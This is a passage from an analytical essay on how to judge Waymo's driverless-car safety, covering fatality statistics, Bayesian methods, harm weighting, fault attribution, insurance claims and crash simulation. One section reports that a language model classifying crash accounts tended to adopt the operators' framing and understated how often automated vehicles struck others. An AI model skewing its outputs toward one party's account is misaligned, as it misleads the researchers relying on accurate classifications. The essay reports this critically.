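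The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. According to CBS News Texas' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police believe that an SUV hit a man and knocked him into the opposite lane, where a Waymo car hit him. Waymo says its car had slowed to about 5 miles per hour and the man struck its left rear.

Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A comparison by crash involvement still has to count all three, because the 4,895 human involvements also include drivers who were not at fault.

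Two of the deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles on Waymo's hub, which run to June 2026 and exclude Dallas. At the Institute's human rate, we would expect about six fatal involvements over that distance. Two is 67% fewer than six, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. At the human rate, the chance of two or fewer would be 6%. This is encouraging but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Waymo publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one.

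Each death raises the mileage needed:

| Fatal involvements so far | Miles needed to reject equality with human drivers at 95% (one-sided), millions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 |
| 1 | 215 |
| 2 | 286 |
| 3 | 352 |

With two deaths, Waymo was about 15 million miles short of the 286 million threshold in June, and its cars were adding roughly that much every month. They may well have passed it in July, but the Dallas death then raised the threshold to 352 million. These thresholds hold for a single test on a date chosen in advance. Checking every month and stopping at the first good result makes a false positive more likely. As a partial safeguard, Waymo's stated policy is to publish its benchmarks beforehand and to test an outcome once earlier calculations indicate that an effect could be detected.

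The count of Waymo's fatal involvements may already be out of date. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 that left one person with life-threatening injuries. If that person dies, the count will rise by two, because two Waymo cars were in the crash.

The baseline is a larger worry because the Institute's human rate covers every type of vehicle, including motorcycles, and fast roads on which Waymo had no crashes. People are more likely to die in fast crashes and on motorcycles, so the human rate for passenger cars on Waymo's mix of streets is probably lower than 0.022. If it were half that, the expected number would be three, and we could learn almost nothing from a count of two.

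Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone can't be used as an estimate of the reduction in deaths. Only about three Waymo crashes fall in that category. If both deaths are among them, deaths make up most of Waymo's total but only about a tenth of the human total (six in 58, mixing the Institute's baseline with Waymo's). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

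Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These are good results, but Waymo ran the study itself and tested only situations in which people had failed, so the sample could not include a fatal crash that only a computer would cause.

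### Testing before release

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to establish safety.

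Their figure of 275 million is about twice the 136 million from the Institute's data because they counted deaths on all American roads, whereas the Institute counts each vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways.

Commercial fleets can now reach the smaller of these targets. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, 275 million miles would take about a year and a half, while 11 billion would take 60 years. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, 286 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing it. But a company can only drive that far by putting many cars on public roads, so the public takes the risk before the evidence about deaths arrives.

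Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument about aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such software is typically required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need to see three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand machines more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli also examined models that predict future reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and found that these still required far too much testing.

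Human driving is a much easier target than the aircraft requirement. Human drivers are involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is one per 1.8 million hours, about 550 times the rate the aircraft requirement allows. A large fleet can eventually measure such a rate.

### Evidence from before the first mile

The rule of three ignores everything engineers know about a system except its record. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two reliability researchers in London, showed that a record by itself is weak evidence of future reliability. Someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only about even odds that it will run for another 1,000.

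Bayesian statistics can combine the driving record with other evidence, such as design reviews, simulation and track tests. An assessor uses that other evidence to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates, then updates them as the miles accumulate. But hardly anyone can defend a complete set of probabilities for the failure rate of new software, and the choice can tilt the result toward the answer the assessor wants. Strigini, Littlewood, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a modest belief, and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with it.

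Suppose the earlier evidence justifies 50% confidence that a fleet's rate of fatal involvement is at most a tenth of the human rate, or 0.0022 per million miles. In the least favourable case, half the probability sits at exactly 0.0022 and the other half just above the human rate of 0.022. The second half represents a fleet that is worse than human drivers, but by so little that a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n million miles without a fatal involvement, our confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers should be at least:

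0.5 × e^(−0.0022n) ÷ [0.5 × e^(−0.0022n) + 0.5 × e^(−0.022n)]

After 50 million miles, the assessor's confidence is 0.448 ÷ (0.448 + 0.166), or 73%. Reaching 95% takes about 149 million miles. It would have taken 38 million if the assessor had started with 90% confidence, and 260 million with 10%. Good evidence from before deployment can therefore replace more than 200 million miles of driving, but only if the initial confidence is justified, and the assessor cannot check that very well from a few tens of millions of miles.

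The method becomes much harsher after a fatal crash. If the true rate could be zero, the least favourable case puts the optimistic half of the probability there. A single fatal crash then rules that half out, and confidence drops to zero. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a floor, a rate that no vehicle could plausibly beat. Cars in traffic do have such a floor, since other drivers will sometimes hit them, but the result depends heavily on where the assessor puts it. With Waymo's two deaths in 271.3 million miles and the same initial confidence of 50%, a floor at a tenth of the human rate gives a final confidence of 68%. A floor at a hundredth gives 4%, because two deaths would be very unlikely for a fleet that good, so the method favours the explanation that the fleet is less safe.

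### Do old miles still count?

All these calculations count the 271 million miles as a single test of one driver, but Waymo's software changes repeatedly. On the strictest view, the mileage count restarts at zero with every release. At the rate Waymo was driving in early 2026, a release would have to stay in service unchanged for about nine months to reach 136 million miles, and by then it would be obsolete.

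Waymo pools data from its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would weaken the statistics and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. It adds that recent driving dominates the total. Comparing an earlier edition of Waymo's hub with the current one supports this, since at least a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Results for common crashes have also been fairly steady. Teoh and colleagues cite Teoh and Kidd (2017), which found that Google's self-driving car project, Waymo's predecessor, had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, close to the 68% in the newer study. Pooling is reasonable for crashes like these, but it requires a stronger assumption for deaths, because an update could introduce a rare and lethal fault without visibly changing the overall crash rate.

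New cities raise the same problem, and insurers have to put a price on it. They have a standard tool called credibility theory, which blends a city's own record with the average for all cities:

estimated rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = city's miles ÷ (city's miles + K)

The constant K is larger when cities resemble one another or when their records are noisy. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The crash rates are much higher than those for injury crashes because the federal reports include many minor incidents.

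| City | Crashes | Estimated miles, millions | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own record (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record would get half the weight in its estimate only after that much driving. Even Phoenix had not reached that mileage in this period. Austin's alarming rate has little effect on its blended estimate because it is based on few miles.

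The table's rates are also probably too high for Austin and too low for Phoenix, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage. The estimates use each city's share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025, which gives Austin 6.3% and Phoenix 40%. According to Waymo's hub, Austin accounted for about 11% of the four cities' new miles in the first half of 2026, and Phoenix for 26%.

For a city with no record, Jang weights the evidence from existing cities by how closely they resemble the new one in road layout, population and human crash history. The estimate for Boston relies mostly on data from San Francisco, and the estimate for Denver mostly on data from Austin and Phoenix. The resulting intervals are very wide. Miami's 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250.

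The central estimates for the three new cities are harder to believe. They lie between 0.68 and 1.18, less than half the rate in Phoenix, the safest of the four existing cities. This is probably because the model does not carry over the effect of the software version that nearly all the cars were running. About 99% of the crashes have the same version label, and Waymo publishes no mileage by version, so it is impossible to tell from the public data whether one release is safer than another.

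Jang also predicted crashes in each of the four cities using only data from the other three. Assuming a single rate for every city gave much worse predictions than allowing rates to differ. Giving more weight to similar cities did no better than treating all cities as equally similar, but Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to detect any advantage. So there is good reason to give less weight to miles driven elsewhere when assessing safety in a new city, but there is not yet a reliable way to decide how much less.

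Jang concedes that a similarity measure based on roads and human crashes could miss dangers specific to machines, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Both have since caused problems for Waymo on freeways, which its published crash comparison excludes. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

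California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling their repeated incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard. The company suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said the incursions caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to a crash count. Even if all three cars had crashed, the crashes would not have been independent, as the Poisson model assumes, because the cars ran the same software and met the same construction zone.

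## Do machines and people fail in the same situations, and how can unlike harms be added up?

Driverless cars and human drivers tend to crash in different ways. Driverless cars rarely run off the road or hit a pole, and many of their crashes happen while they are stopped. Comparing total harm therefore means adding up unlike harms, and someone has to decide how much a scraped bumper, a broken leg and a death should each count.

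### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares how likely each type of crash is once a crash has happened, rather than how often crashes happen. The data on automated vehicles come from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). After removing duplicates and incidents outside the study's scope, Jang had 2,450 from 2021 to 2026. The data on human drivers come from a national sample of police-reported crashes that stops in 2024, so the comparison uses only the 828 automated-vehicle incidents from 2021 to 2024, and mainly the 576 of them with no human driver in the vehicle.

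Jang gave the company's account of each incident to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sorted the incident into one of the federal crash types. Jang then had to exclude incidents too minor to appear in police records. There is no agreed way to do this, so Jang tried five definitions, some based on injuries, airbags and towing and others on whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

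Two differences between driverless and human-driven crashes appeared under every definition. Single-vehicle crashes, such as leaving the road or hitting a fixed object, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, at 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human-driven ones. Turn-across-path crashes, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human-driven share.

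A smaller share does not have to mean a lower rate. The two are related as follows:

ratio of shares = rate ratio for one crash type ÷ rate ratio for all crashes

Figures from Teoh and colleagues show how much comparing shares of crashes can differ from comparing rates per mile. Being hit from behind in a two-vehicle crash accounted for 20% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes but only 11% of human drivers' crashes. Yet Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers' cars. Waymo's share was nearly twice as high (0.60 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 1.9) because its rate of other crashes was lower by an even larger percentage.

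The opposite can also happen. If a company's cars crashed three times as often per mile as human drivers, and the share of their crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.4 times the human share, they would have 20% more single-vehicle crashes per mile than people do. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers, although Waymo had only four of them.

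### How firm are the two differences?

The single-vehicle result is firmer, even though the language model's crash types agreed with the coded fields in the federal reports only 74% of the time. The model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that the fields identify and wrongly added some others, so correcting its errors makes single-vehicle crashes an even smaller share of driverless crashes.

The turn-across-path result is weaker because the coded fields record where two vehicles touched but not which way they were heading. Jang couldn't check the model directly, so instead counted every collision in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. This must overstate the number of turn-across-path crashes, yet the share was only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share.

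However, when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated vehicles operate, the same test gave a ratio of 1.24. The test counts many turning crashes of other types, so this result doesn't refute the finding. But in the comparison with the best-matched conditions, the finding depends on the language model having sorted the crashes correctly.

Classifications by human readers offer some support. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a team of NHTSA analysts classified 1,437 crashes of light automated vehicles and put only 3% in the turn-across-path category. But the team did not compare these crashes with those of human drivers, and its total includes many trivial contacts.

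### Towed cars and empty cars

Towing usually indicates a serious crash, but much less reliably for automated vehicles. In 791 of the 2,450 incidents, only the automated vehicle was towed, while in 159 the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to companies collecting any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged.

Counting any tow as a sign of severity can create differences that aren't real. When Jang did so, the share of reversing crashes was 10.3 times the human share, and the share of same-direction sideswipes was 2.2 times the human share. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34.

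Empty cars also distort comparisons of severity. Of the 167 driverless crashes in Jang's severity comparison, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 14% when the automated vehicle was empty and 44% when it was occupied. Counting only occupied automated vehicles narrows the gap with human drivers from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is rough because, as Jang notes, cars carrying passengers may travel on different routes, at different times and at different speeds from cars driving to their next pickup.

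The effect could be larger. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 15 of the 33 crashes with an occupied Waymo car (45%) involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 42% for human drivers. Empty cars could therefore explain the whole gap in that sample.

Either way, the gap concerns injuries per crash and is separate from Waymo's 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes per mile.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

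An earlier study seems to contradict Jang's finding about turns. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five crashes involving human drivers. They matched crashes by road type, location (the same place or a similar one nearby), day of the week and approximate time. Within these matched sets, the odds of a crash being the automated one were 5.25 times higher if it happened at dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 times higher if the vehicle was turning.

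Abdel-Aty and Ding describe these as conditions in which automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers, but their data can't show that. They compared crashes only with other crashes, and they say that they were studying how the crashes differ. Suppose automated vehicles crashed 80% less often than people by day and 20% less often at dusk. Dusk crashes would then make up a larger share of the automated vehicles' crashes than of people's, even though the vehicles crashed less often than people at both times.

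The dawn-and-dusk result is also fragile. According to Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplementary data, only about 14 of the 548 crashes (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk, roughly half the 4.89% share among all the human crashes they collected. Matching by time of day may have contributed to the reversal, because two crashes at the same place and hour will differ in recorded lighting mostly due to the season, or because one person wrote "dusk" where another would have written "dark".

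The two studies' results on turning differ partly because they define it differently. If a robotaxi is waiting to turn right and someone hits it from behind, Abdel-Aty and Ding count a turning crash, but Jang counts a rear-end crash. If the robotaxi is going straight and a human driver turns left in front of it, Jang counts a turn-across-path crash, but Abdel-Aty and Ding record the robotaxi as going straight. Automated vehicles could therefore have an unusually large share of turning crashes by Abdel-Aty and Ding's definition and an unusually small share of turn-across-path crashes by Jang's. Abdel-Aty and Ding also included test vehicles with people at the wheel, some of whom were driving manually at the time.

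### Weighing a death against a scrape

Governments already put weights on different harms when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The United States starts with the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated 2026) puts at $14.2 million for 2025. This is a value for reducing small risks, not a price for any particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

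Injuries count as fractions of a death. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates lorries and buses, gives these weights:

| Harm to one person | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million per death | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 0.003 | $43,000 | 333 |
| Moderate injury | 0.047 | $667,000 | 21 |
| Serious injury | 0.105 | $1.5 million | 9.5 |
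| Severe injury | 0.266 | $3.8 million | 3.8 |
| Critical injury | 0.593 | $8.4 million | 1.7 |
| Death | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |

FMCSA then adds costs such as medical care, lost work, property damage and traffic delays. In 2023 dollars, the average lorry or bus crash costs about $49,000 if nobody is hurt, $331,000 if someone is injured and $15.2 million if someone dies. By these figures, one fatal crash counts as much as 46 injury crashes.

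With weights like these, a system can have fewer crashes but cause more harm. In this invented example, people and a machine each drive 100 million miles:

| Type of crash | Weight, $ millions | Human crashes | Human harm, $ millions | Machine crashes | Machine harm, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 0.05 | 300 | 15.0 | 160 | 8.0 |
| Injury | 0.33 | 99 | 32.7 | 37 | 12.2 |
| Fatal | 15.2 | 1 | 15.2 | 3 | 45.6 |
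| Total | | 400 | 62.9 | 200 | 65.8 |

The machine has half as many crashes but causes about 5% more weighted harm. It would cause less if the weight given to a fatal crash were below about $13.7 million. Three fatal crashes account for 69% of the machine's weighted harm, and by chance there could easily have been one or five.

Choosing weights is partly a matter of judgement. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2022) lists several sets of crash costs, some covering only economic losses and others including the wider harm to the people injured. Weights are unnecessary only when one system does better on every kind of harm.

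Waymo's record nearly meets that condition, but its fatal crashes are still too few for a firm conclusion. With the example's weights and the rates in Teoh and colleagues, fatal crashes make up about a third of the harm from human driving. If Waymo's fatal crash rate were 21% above the human rate, the top of the 95% confidence interval for its two deaths in 271.3 million miles, its weighted harm per mile would still be more than 40% lower than that of human drivers. The lorry and bus figures probably overstate the cost of minor car crashes, but even then, halving the two smaller weights would leave Waymo's harm about a quarter lower. We can't yet say that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes, but we can be fairly confident that they cause less harm overall on the roads studied.

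### Harms that leave no crash report

A robotaxi may block an ambulance, or drive past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Neither would add to a crash total, because NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requires companies to report only certain crashes.

Analysts can include such events by estimating the harm they cause on average. If blocking an ambulance raised the patient's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be a thousandth of a death, or $14,200, about a third of the value assigned to a minor injury. If the patient were in cardiac arrest and the delay raised the chance of death by 2 in 100, the expected harm would be $284,000. The probability is hard to estimate because it depends on who was in the ambulance and how long the delay lasted.

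Adding the expected harm from traffic violations to the harm from crashes can count the same harm twice. If a certain violation kills someone once in 100,000 times, each occurrence carries an expected harm of $142, but over enough miles those deaths will also appear in the crash record. Violations are more useful as an early warning for a fleet too small to have had many serious crashes.

### A better average can hide a worse result for some

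Suppose human drivers in a city injure 120 car occupants, 20 pedestrians and 10 cyclists in a year, and machines driving the same miles would injure 40 car occupants, 14 pedestrians and 16 cyclists. Total injuries would fall from 150 to 70, a 53% reduction, but injuries to cyclists would rise by 60%. Weighting injuries by severity wouldn't reveal this, because a cyclist's broken leg would get the same weight as a passenger's.

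A machine can likewise make fewer errors overall but put some patients at greater risk. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of both a common type of cancer (900 cases) and a rare one (100 cases), or 100 cancers in all. A machine that misses 5% of the common type and 25% of the rare one would miss only 70, but a patient with the rare type would be two and a half times as likely to have it missed as with a radiologist.

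To find such a reversal, researchers have to count each group separately, and the counts soon become very small. In the comparison by Teoh and colleagues, crashes with cyclists were the only type for which Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, by 19%. But Waymo had only three such crashes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Companies also report some very minor contacts with cyclists that would probably never reach the police. With about ten crash types to compare, it would not be surprising if one looked worse by chance. The result is a reason to keep counting crashes with cyclists separately, but not evidence that Waymo's cars endanger cyclists more than human drivers do.

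### Fewer crashes per mile, more crashes in total

A lower crash rate reduces the number of crashes only if travel does not grow too much:

total crashes = human miles × human rate + machine miles × machine rate

In a hypothetical city, people drive 100 million miles a year and have 4 crash involvements per million miles, or 400 in all. Robotaxis with half that rate then replace 10 million of those miles but drive 25 million themselves, because they travel empty between passengers and attract people who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. The city's total rises to 90 × 4 + 25 × 2 = 410 crash involvements, even though robotaxis have fewer per mile than human drivers.

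The break-even point, in robotaxi miles per human-driven mile replaced, is one divided by the rate ratio. It is two here and about 3.1 for Waymo's police-reportable crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public.

Cheaper medical scans could have the same effect. If radiologists read 1,000 scans of healthy people and wrongly flag 5%, there are 50 false alarms. If a machine lowers that rate to 3% but makes scans so cheap that a clinic performs 3,000 on healthy people, the number rises to 90.

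## Who or what caused the harm?

Injured people, courts and insurers usually want to know whether the machine caused the harm and whether a human driver would have avoided it. Crash rates do not show either. Researchers have several ways to investigate these questions, and their results can differ for the same crash.

### Five ways to score a crash

Crash involvement is the simplest measure. Physical role describes which vehicle ran into which. A court or an insurer decides legal fault based on whether someone breached a duty, such as keeping a safe distance. Contribution is looser, since a driver, vehicle or road contributes if it helped cause the crash. A counterfactual cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. For a driverless car, the usual question is whether a human driver in its place would have avoided the harm.

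Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined the 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Four of them show how much the five measures can differ. The last three columns are judgements based on Waymo's own short accounts.

| Crash | Involvement | Physical role of the Waymo car | Legal fault | Contribution by the Waymo car | Would a human driver have avoided it? |
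|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pickup truck comes loose from its tow and rolls back into a stopped Waymo car (Los Angeles) | Yes | Struck | Not Waymo's | None | Almost certainly not |
| A Waymo car brakes suddenly for a cat, and several cars run into it and one another (Phoenix) | Yes | Struck | Probably the drivers behind | Possibly, if it detected the cat late | Unclear |
| A Waymo car stops partly between two lanes, and a driver scrapes its side while passing (San Francisco) | Yes | Struck | Probably the passing driver, perhaps shared | Probably | Quite possibly |
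| A Waymo car's front wheel comes off (Austin) | Yes | No other vehicle | Perhaps whoever built or maintained the car | Yes, but not by its software | Not in the same car |

The Austin crash shows why a counterfactual must specify the alternative exactly. A human driving the same car would also have lost the wheel, but a passenger who had taken an ordinary taxi would have been in a different car.

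Understanding AI judged other road users mostly or completely at fault in 37 of the 45 crashes. Fault was less clear in another four: the cat, the car between lanes and two sideswipes by lorries on narrow streets. The last four involved no driving mistake. One was the lost wheel, and in the other three a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Waymo's cars sound a warning to passengers who are getting out, but it may not always be loud enough. Whether one attributes those three injuries to the passenger, the warning or the choice of stopping place depends on what one counts as part of the system.

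### The same test for both sides

Comparing only the crashes that were the machine's fault with all human crashes overstates the machine's safety relative to human drivers. Suppose a machine drives exactly as people do. Over the same distance, the machine and the human drivers are each involved in 100 crashes and are at fault in 50 of them. Comparing the machine's 50 at-fault crashes with all 100 human crashes would wrongly show a 50% reduction.

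Comparing the crashes Waymo's car mainly contributed to with all crashes involving human drivers overstates Waymo's advantage. Teoh and colleagues judged the car to be a definite or possible primary contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless police-reportable crashes, or 0.20 per million miles. That is 95% below the rate of 4.06 for all human crash involvements. But a crash between two human drivers usually has one main contributor, so the average driver is the main contributor in roughly half of such crashes. Waymo's rate would be about 90% below half the human rate, so the original comparison makes it look half as large relative to the human rate as it should.

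Even the fairer figure of 90% exceeds the 68% reduction in all crash involvements. That makes sense, because a careful driver can avoid causing crashes more easily than avoid crashes caused by careless people. The 68% figure is still more reliable because it doesn't depend on judgements about who contributed to a crash.

Applying a fault test to both AI and human drivers can also hide crashes that the AI helps cause. A self-driving car that stops in odd places, for example, could provoke many crashes that are legally other people's fault. Counting every crash the car was involved in would include these.

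### Reading the accounts

Teoh and colleagues used the companies' written accounts to judge both which crashes were police-reportable and whether the automated vehicle contributed to them. Across all companies, with or without a human driver aboard, they considered the automated vehicle a definite primary contributor in 14 of 159 police-reportable crashes and a possible one in another nine. Those 23 crashes are about 14% of the total.

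The automated vehicle struck the other party in nearly the same number of crashes, 22, but not all of them were the same crashes. In five crashes with cyclists, for example, it struck the cyclist in one but was a likely primary contributor in three. The two counts can differ because a cyclist can ride into a car that has just cut across the cyclist's path.

Vehicles with nobody at the wheel were likely primary contributors in 19 of 105 crashes (18%), compared with 4 of 53 (8%) when a human driver was aboard. Human supervisors may have prevented some crashes that the software would otherwise have caused. But the counts are small enough that chance could explain this difference, as well as the one between Cruise (9 of 41) and Waymo (10 of 64) in driverless operation.

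A bigger weakness is that the companies wrote these accounts and redacted part of nearly all of them. Also, no one read the human drivers' crash reports in the same way, so the 14% has no measured human baseline.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang found a sign that an operator's wording can affect how a language model classifies a crash. The model sorted crashes by type and labelled the automated vehicle as the striking or the struck party. The coded fields in the federal reports listed it as the striking party in 26 crashes, but the model gave the same label in only seven of them. Relying on the model would have cut the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other party from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang attributes the difference to the model tending to adopt the operator's framing, despite instructions to consider only the physical contact.

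The instructions may have contributed to the model's errors. They told the model not to reason about fault, but they also defined a struck vehicle as one that was stationary or "lawfully-proceeding" when the other made contact. A model following that definition could classify a car as struck when it had hit someone while obeying the rules. Whatever their cause, the errors favoured the companies, so Jang used the coded fields for the main analysis. Human readers may be harder to sway, but Teoh and colleagues did not test their own judgements of contribution against the coded fields.

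### Who runs into whom

Jang's main analysis of physical role uses the number of times a type of vehicle gets hit as a proxy for its mileage, a method called quasi-induced exposure. The method assumes that drivers who get hit through no fault of their own are roughly a random sample of the traffic.

A rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars for human drivers as a whole must be 1. Among rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for automated vehicles (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Other ways of selecting crashes gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. Excluding Waymo gave 0.143, but with an interval from 0 to 0.45.

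The ratio combines two comparisons with human drivers:

striking ratio = relative rate of hitting others ÷ relative rate of getting hit

A low ratio could mean that automated vehicles seldom hit the car in front, that other drivers often hit them, or both. Abrupt braking that provoked crashes would therefore lower the ratio and make automated vehicles look safer. If it made other drivers hit them twice as often per mile as they hit human-driven vehicles, a ratio of 0.121 would mean that automated vehicles hit others at 24% of the human rate, not 12%.

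Jang looked for signs that automated vehicles contribute to crashes by braking or stopping unexpectedly. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were stationary at impact less often than human-driven vehicles in the same position (52% against 65%). But this is weak evidence about braking, because it doesn't show how suddenly a car slowed before the impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, against 6% for human-driven vehicles. Some of those automated vehicles may have stopped where other drivers did not expect it.

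Waymo's mileage allows a better check. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars rear-ended others at 0.09 times the human rate and were rear-ended at 0.60 times the human rate. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives 0.15, close to Jang's ratio. There is therefore no sign that Waymo's ratio is low because its cars are hit often. If anything, the ratio understates how rarely they rear-end other cars. However, these figures rest on only two crashes in which a Waymo car struck another and 13 in which it was struck, and no comparable check exists for the other companies.

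### What insurers pay for

Insurance claims come closer to legal fault, because people normally claim on another driver's liability insurance when they hold that driver responsible. In Waymo's study with Swiss Re, Waymo had two injury claims and nine property-damage claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same postcodes would have had about 26 injury claims and 78 property-damage claims over that distance, so Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property-damage claims.

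This method applies the same test to both sides and doesn't depend on a researcher reading the company's account, but it is still an imperfect measure of fault. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that insurers pay claims for many reasons other than responsibility. An insurer may settle a weak case because fighting it would cost more. A large company may attract claims that nobody would make against a private driver, while recordings from the car's cameras may discourage others. Nobody has measured these effects separately.

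Waymo (2024) went further and called the study robust evidence that it "had no responsibility in the vast majority of the collisions", which doesn't follow from claims per mile. If Waymo's cars had 90% fewer collisions and 90% fewer claims, the share of collisions for which it was responsible could be the same as for human drivers. Estimating that share requires dividing claims by collisions. The reduction was larger for injury claims (92%) than for injury crashes (82% on Waymo's hub), which suggests fewer claims per injury crash. But the two figures cover different periods and define injuries differently, so this is only a rough indication.

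### Replaying a crash with a different driver

Simulation can estimate what would have happened with a different driver by putting that driver into a reconstructed crash. Waymo's study covered 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, over a decade, according to Axios' *Waymo study* (2021).

In simulations where Waymo's software replaced the driver who had to react, it prevented 82% of the crashes and, according to Waymo, reduced the risk of serious injury in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind, and neither braking nor steering would have helped.

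Beating the original drivers is a low bar, since police had recorded many of them as impaired. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore used Waymo's NIEON model of a sober driver whose eyes are already on the hazard. They took 16 cases in which the simulated Waymo car still had to brake or swerve urgently, and put the NIEON model in its place:

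| 16 urgent conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions is only two cases. The injury result is more consistent, since Waymo's software had the lower risk in all 16 cases.

NIEON models only a human driver's last-second reaction. It starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from the software's earlier caution. A real person might have arrived faster or followed more closely. Isolating the reaction is useful for engineers, but the test doesn't show what would have happened if a person had driven the whole trip.

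The result also depends on how quickly the imaginary human driver reacts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing one parameter of the reaction-time model has an effect much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The paper uses the comparison between the software and this imaginary driver as an acceptance test, so whoever sets the parameter partly decides whether the software passes.

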